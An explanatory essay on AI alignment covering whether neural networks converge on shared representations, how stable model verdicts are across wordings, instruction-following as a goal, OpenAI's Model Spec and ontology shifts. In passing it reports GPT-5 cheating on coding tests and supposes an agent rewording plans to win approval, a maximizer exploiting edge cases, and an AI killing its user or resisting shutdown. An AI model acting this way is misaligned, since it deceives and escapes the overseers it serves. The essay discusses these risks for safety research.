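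A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Huh and colleagues gave two networks the same pictures and measured how many of each picture's nearest neighbours were the same in both. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks tended to agree more with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

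Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. One limitation they mention is that different senses carry different information. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, so systems with different sensors may never fully agree.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from how researchers measure it, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of points at once, and they give a positive score even to unrelated networks. For one common measure, if both networks produced d random numbers for each of n pictures, the score would be about

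d / (n + d)

on a scale from 0 to 1. (This is a simplified calculation, not a formula from the paper.) With 1,000 pictures, unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if d were 100 and 0.5 if d were 1,000. Larger networks usually produce longer lists, so they would seem to converge even if they had nothing in common. Counting shared neighbours is much safer. With ten neighbours for each of 1,000 pictures, the overlap expected by chance is only about 1%.

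Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, pairing one network's representation of a picture with the other network's representation of a different picture. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced. Most of the convergence in the whole-arrangement measures then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, even across pictures and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

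Goals need more than shared neighbourhoods. Two networks could both place manufactured diamond between mined diamond and cubic zirconia and still differ on whether it counts as diamond. They could also differ on whether a nearly fair wage counts as fair. Shared neighbourhoods should help an AI find roughly what someone is talking about, but they don't settle these edge cases, and a maximizer may seek them out.

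Researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may reflect chance correlations rather than a shared reality. Most of the work concerns static data such as images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have largely not explored whether the hypothesis extends to models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent needs to pursue any goal.

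### Would a model's verdicts stay the same?

Networks could agree about concepts and still give unstable answers. If a model's verdict on a plan depends on how someone describes it, an agent can seek approval by looking for a more favorable description. To compare physical and moral verdicts, researchers could ask the same model both kinds of question in many wordings, first about familiar cases and then about unfamiliar ones, and count how often its answers change.

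The counts would be harder to interpret for moral questions. Suppose a model says in 18 of 20 wordings that a stone is diamond, and in 18 of 20 that a certain lie was justified. A laboratory can check whether the two other answers about the stone were wrong. The two about the lie may be errors, or the new wording may have suggested something relevant, such as a different motive. The model could therefore be more reliable on either question, even though the scores are equal.

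Stable verdicts wouldn't guarantee stable behaviour either. A stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of coding problems, although the tests were as exact as before.

### Following instructions as a third kind of goal

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, argues that developers should give the first AGIs the goal of following instructions as their users meant them, rather than a physical goal or human values. Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee doesn't get them by taking sales from another product. Even an employee who is sure that the boss secretly wants a holiday asks before clearing the boss's calendar.

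The main attraction of an AI that follows instructions is that nobody has to decide in advance what the far future should look like. Users can give an instruction, see what happens and change their minds, and they can tell the AI to stop just as they would give any other instruction. They can also ask it what it expects a plan to do. Herd thinks language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and that careful questioning could catch many of the remaining errors.

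The proposal depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to keep asking. Herd also warns that a powerful AI might take the goal to an extreme, for instance by killing its user after the first instruction so that nothing can interrupt it. An AI that wants to obey future instructions also has some reason to resist shutdown, which would prevent it from obeying them. Herd considers the approach better than trying to give an AGI human values, but probably less wise than pausing development.

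OpenAI has chosen something similar for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. In October 2026, the company reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, so the target isn't pure obedience. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

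OpenAI's new Model Spec is meant to rule out both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think, and raise these points with the user. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made. Mowshowitz also notes that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before.

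### What could happen to "intent" in a new ontology?

The user's intent helps with doubtful cases as long as the user can understand the question. An engineer who wants diamond for cooling electronics may never have thought about isotopes, but could answer a question about them once the AI explained why they matter.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers what happens when no explanation is possible. The chapter imagines humans devoted to doing what ants want, by the ants' own concepts, when a fungus starts killing the colonies. Humans who do only the jobs ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, can't help. Humans who may take any action an ant would recognize can lead infected ants away from the colony, but can't develop an antifungal.

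In the last version, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, a council decides that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options would no longer be the same kind of creature.

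OpenAI's Spec asks the model to help users reflect, rather than obey them literally or guess privately at what they want. But people can't reflect on options they can't grasp, just as ants can't reflect on space travel. An AI with such options would have to avoid them or guess. If the AI's own ontology had changed, it would also need to identify its users and their instructions in its new model of the world before it could do either.

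A physical request has some advantage here. If someone asks for a diamond and the AI makes one by a method no human could follow, the result is still a diamond, and the user can test it. But if someone asks the AI to improve their life, the best result may itself be something they have no concept of. In both cases, the method might have side effects the user couldn't recognize, so the advantage applies only to the requested object.

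### Models that learned from us

Conitzer allows that AI might never get so far ahead of people that we couldn't follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. But Conitzer doubts this, pointing out that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. Conitzer also suggests that the alignment methods researchers can test today are the ones least likely to work on an AI that far beyond us.

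Today's language models follow instructions well partly because they learned from people's descriptions of the world. They therefore largely share our ontology, and instructions have never had to be translated between very different ontologies. We can infer little from their success about a system that has worked out its own physics and psychology and no longer describes the world in our terms.

The convergence of networks could be a reason for optimism, since a system that learned mostly from its own experiments might still end up with concepts like ours. But the networks may be converging because they learn from what humans photograph and write about, rather than because they model the same world. The pictures and captions in Huh and colleagues' tests came from people, and Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data.

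Researchers could study the question more directly by training a model only on text from before the discovery of the atomic nucleus. They would teach it to follow instructions about carbon and about cruelty, then train it on modern physics and biology and check which instructions it still followed as people would want. The model would undergo a real ontology shift, although one that people have already been through.
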